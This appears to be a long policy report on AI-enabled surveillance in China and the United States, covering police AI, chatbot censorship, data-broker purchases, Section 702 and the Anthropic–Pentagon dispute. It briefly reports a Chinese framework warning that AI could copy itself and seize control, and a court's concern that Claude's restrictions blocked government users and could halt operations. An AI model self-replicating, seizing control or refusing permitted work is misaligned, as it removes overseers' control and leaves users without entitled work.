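The effect is 0.92 with an average stock and 0.69, a quarter lower, with a stock one standard deviation above average. Where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, perhaps because somebody still had to watch the footage.

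Facial recognition in public banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest. This makes it less plausible that cities with a lot of AI differ in unrest simply because they are richer or better run.

The evidence that AI suppresses unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads police to buy AI. Although the weather is close to random, the police's stock of AI isn't, and a force that buys a lot of AI may also have become harsher in other ways. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. News reports in China miss some unrest, although the economists found similar numbers in data from Radio Free Asia. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

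They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is fairly direct evidence that AI lets a state monitor people with fewer staff, though the home visits in Xinjiang show that it still needs many.

### What the companies gained

Beraja and colleagues also followed companies whose first government contract came from a security agency in an area with recent unrest. Over the next two years, these companies produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers and three or four were for governments. The companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contracts came from other public bodies in areas with similar unrest.

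Companies probably sell surveillance systems to the Chinese state partly for the money and partly for the data. In 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Few private customers could offer a company that many faces to work with, and what it learns from them can improve the products it sells to shops and offices. These systems also give the state more control over the population.

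A company may take part in this exchange just to win the contract, whether or not it cares about suppressing protests. Its improved software then makes the next round of surveillance more effective. The risk that an autocratic government will seize a successful business normally discourages innovation, but the economists suggest that the government has more reason to leave a company alone if it relies on that company's products for political control.

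### Language models in censorship and policing

Language models can read messages at low cost, so Chinese agencies and companies are adding them to older surveillance systems such as facial recognition, which can find someone in a crowd but can't read what they write. Ryan and colleagues, writing for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a security think tank, traced this through procurement documents, company filings and job adverts.

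China's use of AI is most advanced in online censorship. The government makes internet companies responsible for removing banned material, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance built AI systems to do this and now sell similar tools to smaller companies. The software deletes obvious violations within seconds and passes doubtful cases to human reviewers. The ASPI researchers concluded from more than 100 job adverts that companies still need people to recognise satire, coded language and sudden changes in what is politically sensitive. They expect that need to shrink, and models have improved a great deal since they wrote.

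Developers also have to censor their chatbots. A 2025 national standard requires them to reject any source of training data if more than 5% of its material is "illegal or undesirable", and to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. The resulting censorship can take the form of a false description, which is harder for readers to notice than a deleted post. When ASPI researchers showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest about human rights in Xinjiang, it described people holding signs with "incorrect statements", according to Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

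Police began using language models more recently. In February 2025 the city of Hangzhou added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to its "City Brain", a platform that combines data from across the city. Police in Weiyuan County, in Gansu province, announced that their own DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. Ryan and colleagues think such uses are still at an early stage. Much of the evidence comes from announcements by agencies and vendors, who have an interest in making their systems sound impressive.

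The most worrying example may be in Shanghai, where prosecutors use language models to review evidence and recommend sentences. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the model recommends prison, or wants to drop a case when the model recommends prosecution, has to explain why and send an approval form to a superior. This discourages leniency, and defendants can do little about it. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, and researchers with inside access to an older Shanghai system found that prosecutors told the defence the system's final recommendation but not its data, methods or accuracy.

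The government is also developing language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated purpose of monitoring what people say in those languages. Most commercial models handle these languages too poorly for this, and companies have little reason to improve them. Until now, people had a little privacy when speaking these languages because few censors understood them.

Some evidence of new surveillance projects comes from people who asked an American chatbot for help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user who asked for help promoting a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another user, probably connected to a government body, asked for a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". OpenAI banned both, but couldn't confirm that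 any government had used the probe. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that were also used to ask for help designing systems to monitor social media.

Online influence campaigns can still take considerable work, even with AI. In February 2026, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user had tried to undermine support for Japan's prime minister. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such cases at OpenAI, called these operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI says people who run such campaigns typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

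### Exports

Ryan and colleagues say that China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology and wants to use its minority-language monitoring in countries along the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme. Beraja and colleagues counted 176 export deals by Chinese facial recognition companies. These deals are evidence that the technology is spreading, but they don't show how buyers use it. A city might use the same cameras to find stolen cars or to identify protesters.

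Governments don't need to buy surveillance systems from China. Moscow's metro introduced Sfera, a Russian facial recognition system, as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022, the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests, Sania and colleagues report. They also found that systems from democracies had widely linked data and weak oversight. Stopping Chinese exports might slow the spread of surveillance, but governments would still be tempted to use convenient systems for political purposes.

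### How complete is the surveillance?

Chinese surveillance is less unified than foreign accounts often suggest. The best-known example is "social credit", a loose collection of blacklists, business regulations and local schemes. Its most famous blacklist stops people who ignore court judgments from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. China has no single national score for every citizen, although many people imagine one, and even Sania and colleagues describe social credit as a system for "behavioral scoring".

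The Xinjiang platform also had gaps. Officers could use the app to report that a missing person had left the region, which Human Rights Watch thought would be unnecessary if the platform shared data with police systems elsewhere. The simple rules and exhausted officials also suggest that the platform worked less well than the government advertised. These weaknesses may help a dissident evade the police, but they don't protect people whom the platform flags by mistake.

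Many Chinese citizens also approve of some of these systems. In a 2018 online survey of about 2,200 people by the political scientist Genia Kostka, 80% approved of social credit. People in an autocracy may be reluctant to criticise the government, but fraud and broken contracts are real problems in China, and some people probably do want the state to address them. In a later experiment, students became less supportive after learning that the government could use social credit for repression, so public approval may depend partly on censorship.

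### Rules for companies

China does restrict facial recognition, at least by companies. Under rules in force since June 2025, a business generally can't make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. The rules also ban the technology in hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets, and require organisations that store facial data on 100,000 or more people to register with the authorities. Courts have sometimes sided with individuals. When the law lecturer Guo Bing sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that had started requiring face scans, judges ordered the park to delete his facial data and pay him a small sum.

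The police are much less restricted, because the rules allow cameras in public places where public security requires them. China's government can evidently write detailed rules for a new technology, and it has done so faster than many democracies. But the rules protect people much more from businesses, such as wildlife parks and hotels, than from the state.

### Could AI make the party less secure?

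AI surveillance might also leave China's leaders badly informed. Many former Xinjiang residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything substantial in their messages and calls, and officials had strong incentives to report what their superiors wanted to hear. A model that analyses only cautious messages and flattering reports will probably classify the population as loyal. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma: the more people fear their rulers, the less those rulers can learn about their views. Reports of local unrest may alert Beijing to problems that local officials would rather hide. If facial recognition prevents small protests without fixing their causes, the party may get less warning of a large one.

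It is hard to know how serious this problem is, because surveillance also supplies information that is harder to fake. A state laboratory in Xinjiang has funded research on what phone and checkpoint data reveal about how people behave, regardless of what they say. Such data might show the party who meets whom, but it would be less useful for finding out why people are angry.

The party could also lose control of the technology. Veitch (2025), a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to this as democracies, and that both are handing work to autonomous systems that the law can't hold responsible. One example is AI agents that run on blockchains and control their own money. This argument is mostly about where the technology is heading. The Chinese systems in use so far have given the state more power over its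 citizens and show little sign of having escaped its control.

Chinese officials take seriously the possibility that AI could escape human control. In 2024 TC260, the committee that drafts the censorship standards for chatbots, published a safety framework warning that AI could one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from humans. A second version followed in 2025, the same year Xi Jinping told senior party leaders that AI brings unprecedented risks. Ryan and colleagues point out that Chinese policy treats AI safety as part of keeping the regime secure, so these warnings seem more likely to lead to tighter control of AI companies than to limits on the police.

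## Linked and purchased personal data in the United States

Police in the United States, unlike those in China, usually need a judge's permission to search a home or read someone's email. But federal agencies can learn a lot about people without asking a judge, from records the government already holds and data that companies sell. Since 2025 they have used both more, especially to find immigrants to deport, and courts have stopped only some of this.

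### Sharing records between agencies

In the United States, separate agencies hold tax, health, benefit and immigration records, partly by design. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids an agency from disclosing someone's records without their consent, but the exceptions are broad. For example, an agency can share records for a "routine use" compatible with the reason it collected them, if it first publishes a notice.

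On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos", with the stated aim of stopping waste and fraud. He told agency heads to share unclassified records with one another, and to get "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the privacy laws still applied, and the main lawsuits have been about whether agencies obeyed them.

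Many immigrants without legal status pay tax, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long encouraged them to file returns. In April 2025 the Treasury, which runs the IRS, agreed to give some of their addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The tax secrecy law permits this for certain criminal investigations, but most deportations are civil cases. In May a federal judge declined to block the agreement because its written terms complied with the law. ICE asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000. Three months later another judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, reviewed the transfer itself and ruled that it was probably unlawful because ICE's request hadn't met the law's conditions. She blocked further sharing, but ICE already had the addresses.

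Medicaid pays for the health care of about 79 million people on low incomes. In July 2025 its administrators agreed to give ICE access to these people's records, and a group of states sued. Judge Vince Chhabria blocked ICE from using those states' data in August. In December he let ICE use basic details, such as addresses and immigration status, but not medical information. The Supreme Court had already let Trump's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, see Social Security records while a lawsuit over its access continued.

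American judges acted within months, whereas Robodebt lasted for years. But once an agency has learned someone's address, a judge can't undo that, so a ruling protects people much less after the data is transferred than before.

### Palantir's software

Linked records are more useful with software that can search all of them at once. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir, a data-analysis company, about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. The contract covers choosing whom to deport first, tracking who leaves the country voluntarily, and managing each case from identification to removal.

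ICE also uses a Palantir app called ELITE. According to reporting cited in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026), the app shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. If a score of 80 means an 80% chance that the address is right, about 20 of every 100 visits to such addresses would be to the wrong home.

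Epstein, of the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), makes a broader allegation. He says that Palantir and another contractor, Babel Street, combine data on ordinary Americans and search it for "suspicious activity", such as criticism of the Trump administration. Palantir denies building a master database and says its customers control their own data. The contract is on the public record, but the public evidence for a single file on every American is much weaker. The tax and Medicaid rulings covered only the transfer of records, so ICE can still run this kind of software on any data it obtains lawfully.

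### When police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans "unreasonable searches and seizures". Since 1967, courts have generally treated it as a search when officials intrude on something a person can reasonably expect to keep private. Officials normally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. To get one, they must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to search a particular place or set of records.

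In the 1970s the Supreme Court created a large exception by ruling that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they voluntarily share this information with a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. It did limited damage to privacy when companies knew only a few things about each customer, but a smartphone can share its owner's location with several companies all day.

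*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) narrowed the exception. Prosecutors had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, under a law that required less than probable cause. Five of the nine justices ruled that obtaining at least a week of such records was a search that generally required a warrant. They didn't decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period was also a search.

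In *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled by six to three on 29 June 2026 that police had conducted a search when they obtained Okello Chatrie's phone location data from Google, even though they had seen only about two hours of his movements. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The case began in 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. The police had no suspect, but the robber had seemed to be talking on a phone, so they got a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. Google started with 19 devices and eventually gave the police three names, including Chatrie's. The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

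*Chatrie* is also an example of cultural lag. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. About a year before the Supreme Court ruled, Google had moved the data onto users' own phones, and it said it could no longer answer such warrants. The ruling still matters because many other apps, such as the Starbucks app, collect locations (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026).

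### Buying the data instead

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* were both about data that officials had forced a company to hand over. According to Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*, no court has squarely decided whether officials need a warrant to buy similar data. Privacy campaigners call this gap the data broker loophole, after the companies that collect and sell personal data, such as phone locations.

Data brokers get phone locations in two main ways. They pay app developers to include code that sends them the phone's position, and they collect data from advertising auctions. When an app auctions space for an advert, potential buyers may receive the phone's advertising ID (a code that identifies the device) and its coordinates, and can keep both even if they lose the auction. Other brokers combine the data and resell it. For example, Gravy Analytics served businesses while its subsidiary Venntel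 sold to federal agencies. The profit motive can contribute to government surveillance even if nobody involved wants a surveillance state, because the advertising industry has already paid to collect the data that the government later buys.

ICE has bought two tools from the company Penlink. Newser's *Your Phone Could Lead ICE Right to You* reports that Webloc finds phones that were in a chosen area and traces where else they went, while Tangles monitors social media and detects faces in images. An ICE document quoted in 404 Media's *ICE to Buy Tool that Tracks Locations* describes the supply as "billions of daily location signals from hundreds of millions of mobile devices". The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, resumed buying such data under President Trump. It had stopped under President Biden after its inspector general found that the department had broken the law,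 Senator Ron Wyden told 404 Media.

ICE argues that people voluntarily share their locations when they use apps. In a memo, the agency also seems to argue that this data differs from the records in *Carpenter* because it comes with an advertising ID instead of a name or phone number. The ACLU calls this "a distinction without a difference", since other companies specialise in connecting those IDs to people. The first argument is considerably weaker since *Chatrie*, in which the government made a similar claim about Google users and lost. The best remaining argument is that the seller is willing, so the government isn't forcing anyone to disclose anything. But the people whose movements are sold haven't agreed to it in any meaningful way, and they often don't know about it, which makes it hard for them to bring the lawsuit that would settle the question.

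The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) cancelled its contract for Webloc, a phone-tracking tool, in June 2026. *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (Tau and Durkin Richer, 2026) reports that the agency had run more than 300 Webloc searches without warrants. In an arson case, a prosecutor and a judge questioned the data, and the agency had to get a court order for phone-mast records instead. Michael Cloud, a Republican congressman, asked ATF's director about the purchases at a hearing, and he and Wyden, a Democrat, then pressed the agency until it cancelled the contract. ATF said only that the tool "does not meet our needs".

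Human checks worked well in that case, but they depended on a criminal investigation that put the evidence in front of a judge. An immigration agent who uses a phone's location to find someone's house may never have to explain in court how they found it. The FBI still buys location data. Its director, Kash Patel, told the Senate that the purchases comply with the law and have produced "some valuable intelligence".

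Agencies can also buy ready-made profiles. According to EPIC's coalition letter *Close the Commercial Data Broker Loophole* (2026), ICE has a multi-year contract for CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters product that combines addresses, phone and utility records, vehicle registrations, number plates and social media activity. The letter warns that the contract may cover investigations of voter fraud as well as immigration. Congress can't oversee such purchases well if agencies don't track them, and a 2022 report to the Director of National Intelligence, cited in the letter, found that intelligence agencies didn't know how much commercial data they were collecting or what they were doing with it.

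### Licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars and record their number plates, makes and colours. Police departments in thousands of American towns use them, and many let other departments search their records, so an officer in one state can look for a car in another. Flock says its customers own the data and decide who sees it.

Information from Flock's cameras has spread further than some towns expected. Public records released in 2025 showed local officers running searches on behalf of ICE, which had no general contract with Flock. That year a Texas officer searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff's office said it was worried about her safety, while critics said it was investigating her. In *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Matthew Cavedon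 and Laura Bondank-Harmon (2026) warn that the network can track dissenters.

Courts have mostly allowed number plate cameras because anyone can see a plate on a public road. Two drivers sued Norfolk, Virginia, over its 176 Flock cameras, and a federal judge ruled for the city in January 2026. He thought the network didn't yet record enough of people's movements to count as a search, but left open whether a denser one would. *Chatrie* came later and may not help the drivers much, since Kagan stressed that a phone, unlike a car, follows its owner indoors, though her refusal to set a minimum period of tracking might help them more.

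### Foreign intelligence and Americans' messages

Americans' private messages can also reach the government through Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners they target abroad from US phone and internet companies. A special court approves the rules once a year, so the agencies don't need a warrant for each target. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If an American emails a target, the agencies collect those emails too. The FBI can later search the collection for that American's messages without a warrant.

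FBI staff ran more than 278,000 improper searches under this power between 2020 and early 2022, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Some were for Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the January 6 Capitol attack, journalists and political donors. Tighter rules followed, and Congress wrote some of them into law in 2024. The FBI's reported searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Elizabeth Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the real number may be much higher because the FBI has failed to track all its searches.

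Supporters of the programme think a warrant is unnecessary because the government has already collected the messages lawfully. CSIS's *Section 702* compares this to the FBI getting a fraud suspect's tax returns from the IRS. But collecting data lawfully for one purpose doesn't make every later use lawful, and the comparison is less reassuring now that a judge has found that the IRS probably broke the law by sharing addresses with ICE.

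Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Democratic support had collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies, as Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Collection continues because the special court approved another year of it in March, and the law lets existing orders run until they expire on 17 March 2027.

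Some members of both parties want to renew Section 702 before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, has described a plan to attach the renewal to this year's defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects "a very different 702" if renewal waits until the new Congress, Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

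### From an anonymous post to a home address

Suppose Nora, an American nurse in Ohio, posts anonymously on X about immigration raids she has seen. She has committed no crime, but an official wants to know who she is.

| What the official does | Does a judge have to approve it first? |
|---|---|
| Reads Nora's public posts for clues about her job and town | No |
| Buys data from a delivery service she once logged into with her X account, which links the account to her email address | No, under current practice; courts haven't ruled on purchases |
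| Looks up her email address in a commercial database and finds her name, home address and number plate | No, under current practice |
| Buys phone locations to check which phone spends the night there | Agencies say no; no court has squarely decided |
| Demands her phone's location history from Google or a phone company | Yes, except in an emergency |
| Searches for her car in a licence-plate network | Usually no, though some states restrict it |
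| Demands her private messages from an internet company | Yes, normally |
| Searches the Section 702 collection for messages between her and a foreign target | No, but FBI rules require internal approval |
| Enters her home to search it | Yes, except with consent or in an emergency |

The official has Nora's address by the third row without asking a judge for anything. If the purchased data didn't identify her, the official could send X an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues itself. DHS has used these subpoenas to try to identify people who ran accounts critical of ICE, and withdrew some of the subpoenas after the users went to court. Nora could also go to court, but only if someone told her about the subpoena in time.

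*We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes a similar chain and argues that existing language models could carry it out for whole protest movements. The scenario is hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that an American agency has automated every step. But most steps consist of reading posts and comparing records, which language models do well and at low cost. An investigator who needed a day to identify Nora would probably have ignored her. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about whether the government could use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans.

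### The arguments for and against

Personal data can help the government solve real problems. Congress's auditor estimated that federal agencies made about $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 financial year, and comparing records can catch some of them, such as benefits paid to dead people. Location data can also help police solve crimes when they have no other leads, as it did in *Chatrie*. According to techyes, sheriffs told Congress in 2024 that a ban on buying data would "kneecap law enforcement" and help drug cartels. The administration also argues that ICE can't enforce immigration law without knowing where people live.

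Supporters of Section 702 have a fairly strong case that it is useful. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. House Intelligence Committee Democrats add that the 2024 law made more than 50 reforms, and that agencies capture an American's information only when a foreign target is communicating with or about them. None of these points is a reason the FBI couldn't ask a judge before searching the collected data for an American, at least when there is no emergency. At 7,413 searches a year, the FBI would make about 20 requests a day.

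Criticism crosses party lines. Epstein worries for immigrants, protesters and people seeking abortions. In a statement from his office, Warren Davidson, a Republican congressman, argues that phones are "extensions of our homes" and deserve the same protection. Conservatives who remember the January 6 searches and liberals who oppose ICE have both seen officials they distrust use the same powers.

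This agreement has produced several bills but no general ban. In 2024 the House passed a version of the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court's permission to get. The Senate never passed it. Members reintroduced it in March 2026 as part of a wider surveillance bill. In May a House committee voted to stop the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the US Marshals and ATF from spending money on such data, according to *Espaillat, Lofgren, and Wyden Lead Congressional Efforts to Close Data Broker Loophole* (2026), from Rep. Espaillat's office. That list leaves out ICE and the border agency. In mid-November more than 25 civil society groups were still asking Congress to close the loophole.

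### Fewer people to check the agencies

Often only people inside the government can find out about a secret search or purchase. For example, the inspector general at DHS, who investigates the department from within, found that its purchases of location data had broken the law.

In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. She didn't reinstate the inspectors general, because he could have given notice and fired them again. The DHS inspector general kept his job, but DHS cut almost the entire staff of its civil rights office in March 2025, so people had fewer places to take complaints about the department.

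Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, including Section 702. That left one member, too few for the board to open new investigations. A judge ruled two of the removals unlawful in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. The administration argues that a president must be able to remove officials who exercise executive power. But a board is a much weaker check on the president's agencies when the president can fire members who displease him.

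That May, Patel closed the FBI office that audited the bureau's own compliance with surveillance rules and moved its work to another division. The FBI had created the office in 2020, after serious errors in its surveillance applications. The modest rise in searches for Americans in 2025 doesn't show that agents resumed misusing Section 702. If they did, though, the public would probably be slow to find out, since the improper searches of 2020 to 2022 only became widely known in 2023.

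## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to limit government surveillance through a contract. It refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a risk to national security and cancelled its contracts. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully, and neither has ruled on whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance.

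### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest public account of what followed. Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but its terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't seem to regard those bans as a danger, since it vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top secret clearance while they were in force.

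In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

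Amodei explained his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei didn't think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

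Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because he would be treating Claude as too dangerous to use in the first case and too important to do without in the second. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

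President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors that they could not "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal letters reached the company on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

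The military also kept using Claude during the phase-out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. According to Jordan Ryan's *When the Guardrails Come Off* (2026), Anthropic alleges in its lawsuit that the Pentagon carried out the attack with the help of tools it had just moved to ban.

### What OpenAI accepted

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It said it, too, opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The parts of the contract that OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes and tied the limits on these two uses to existing law and policy. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that nobody should "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data.

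The amended wording is fairly close to what Anthropic wanted on surveillance. But because it includes the word "intentionally", it doesn't cover the case Amodei had described to Michael, in which a model collects more than its user meant it to. The Information reported that Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, and outsiders can't check whether he was right because the deployment is classified.

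The Pentagon was willing to sign with OpenAI, which suggests that it objected less to what the limits covered than to who would interpret them. It may also have objected to Anthropic's public criticism, and the lawsuits were largely about whether it had.

### Why there were two lawsuits

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. One, which Congress first passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law by petitioning the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic could challenge the designation under the older law in an ordinary trial court, so on 9 March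 it filed one case in the D.C. Circuit and another in a trial court in San Francisco.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson |
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The designation under the 2018 law |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks all three measures for the time being | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
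| Main ruling | 27 August: the measures were unlawful | 25 September: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |

The laws also define the danger differently. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design. An American company with a policy disagreement fits much more easily into the second definition.

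### The rulings in California

Lin issued her first ruling 17 days after Anthropic sued. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). The order restored the situation that existed before 27 February but didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude.

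In August she ruled on the whole case. To win its claim that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, Anthropic had to show that:

1. the constitution protected what it had said
2. the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking
3. the speech was a substantial reason for the response.

The government could still win if it proved that it would have done the same thing anyway.

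Anthropic's best evidence was a four-page memo by Michael, which was the government's entire written justification. Michael dated it 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin disagreed, noting that the exclusions had been in place for two years, the private talks had stayed polite, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

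She also found little evidence for the security risk itself. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

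Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment, denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand, and misused the 2010 law. Hegseth's ban on contractors had no basis in that law. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers had already retreated from the ban in court by saying that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

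Lin's ruling gives clearer protection to a company that criticises the government than to one that only refuses its requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, notes that Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech. A supplier that turned down surveillance work without saying so publicly might therefore have a weaker case.

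### The rulings in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The judges weighed that harm against the problem of having a court manage how the military obtains vital AI technology during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that they left the designation in place and promised to decide the case quickly.

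At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto", and that Claude might contain restrictions the government didn't know about. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude. Judges Katsas and Rao worried that AI models are unpredictable. Judge Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

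Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined, and Henderson dissented. He found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation abroad. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". He was especially concerned that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

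The majority rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

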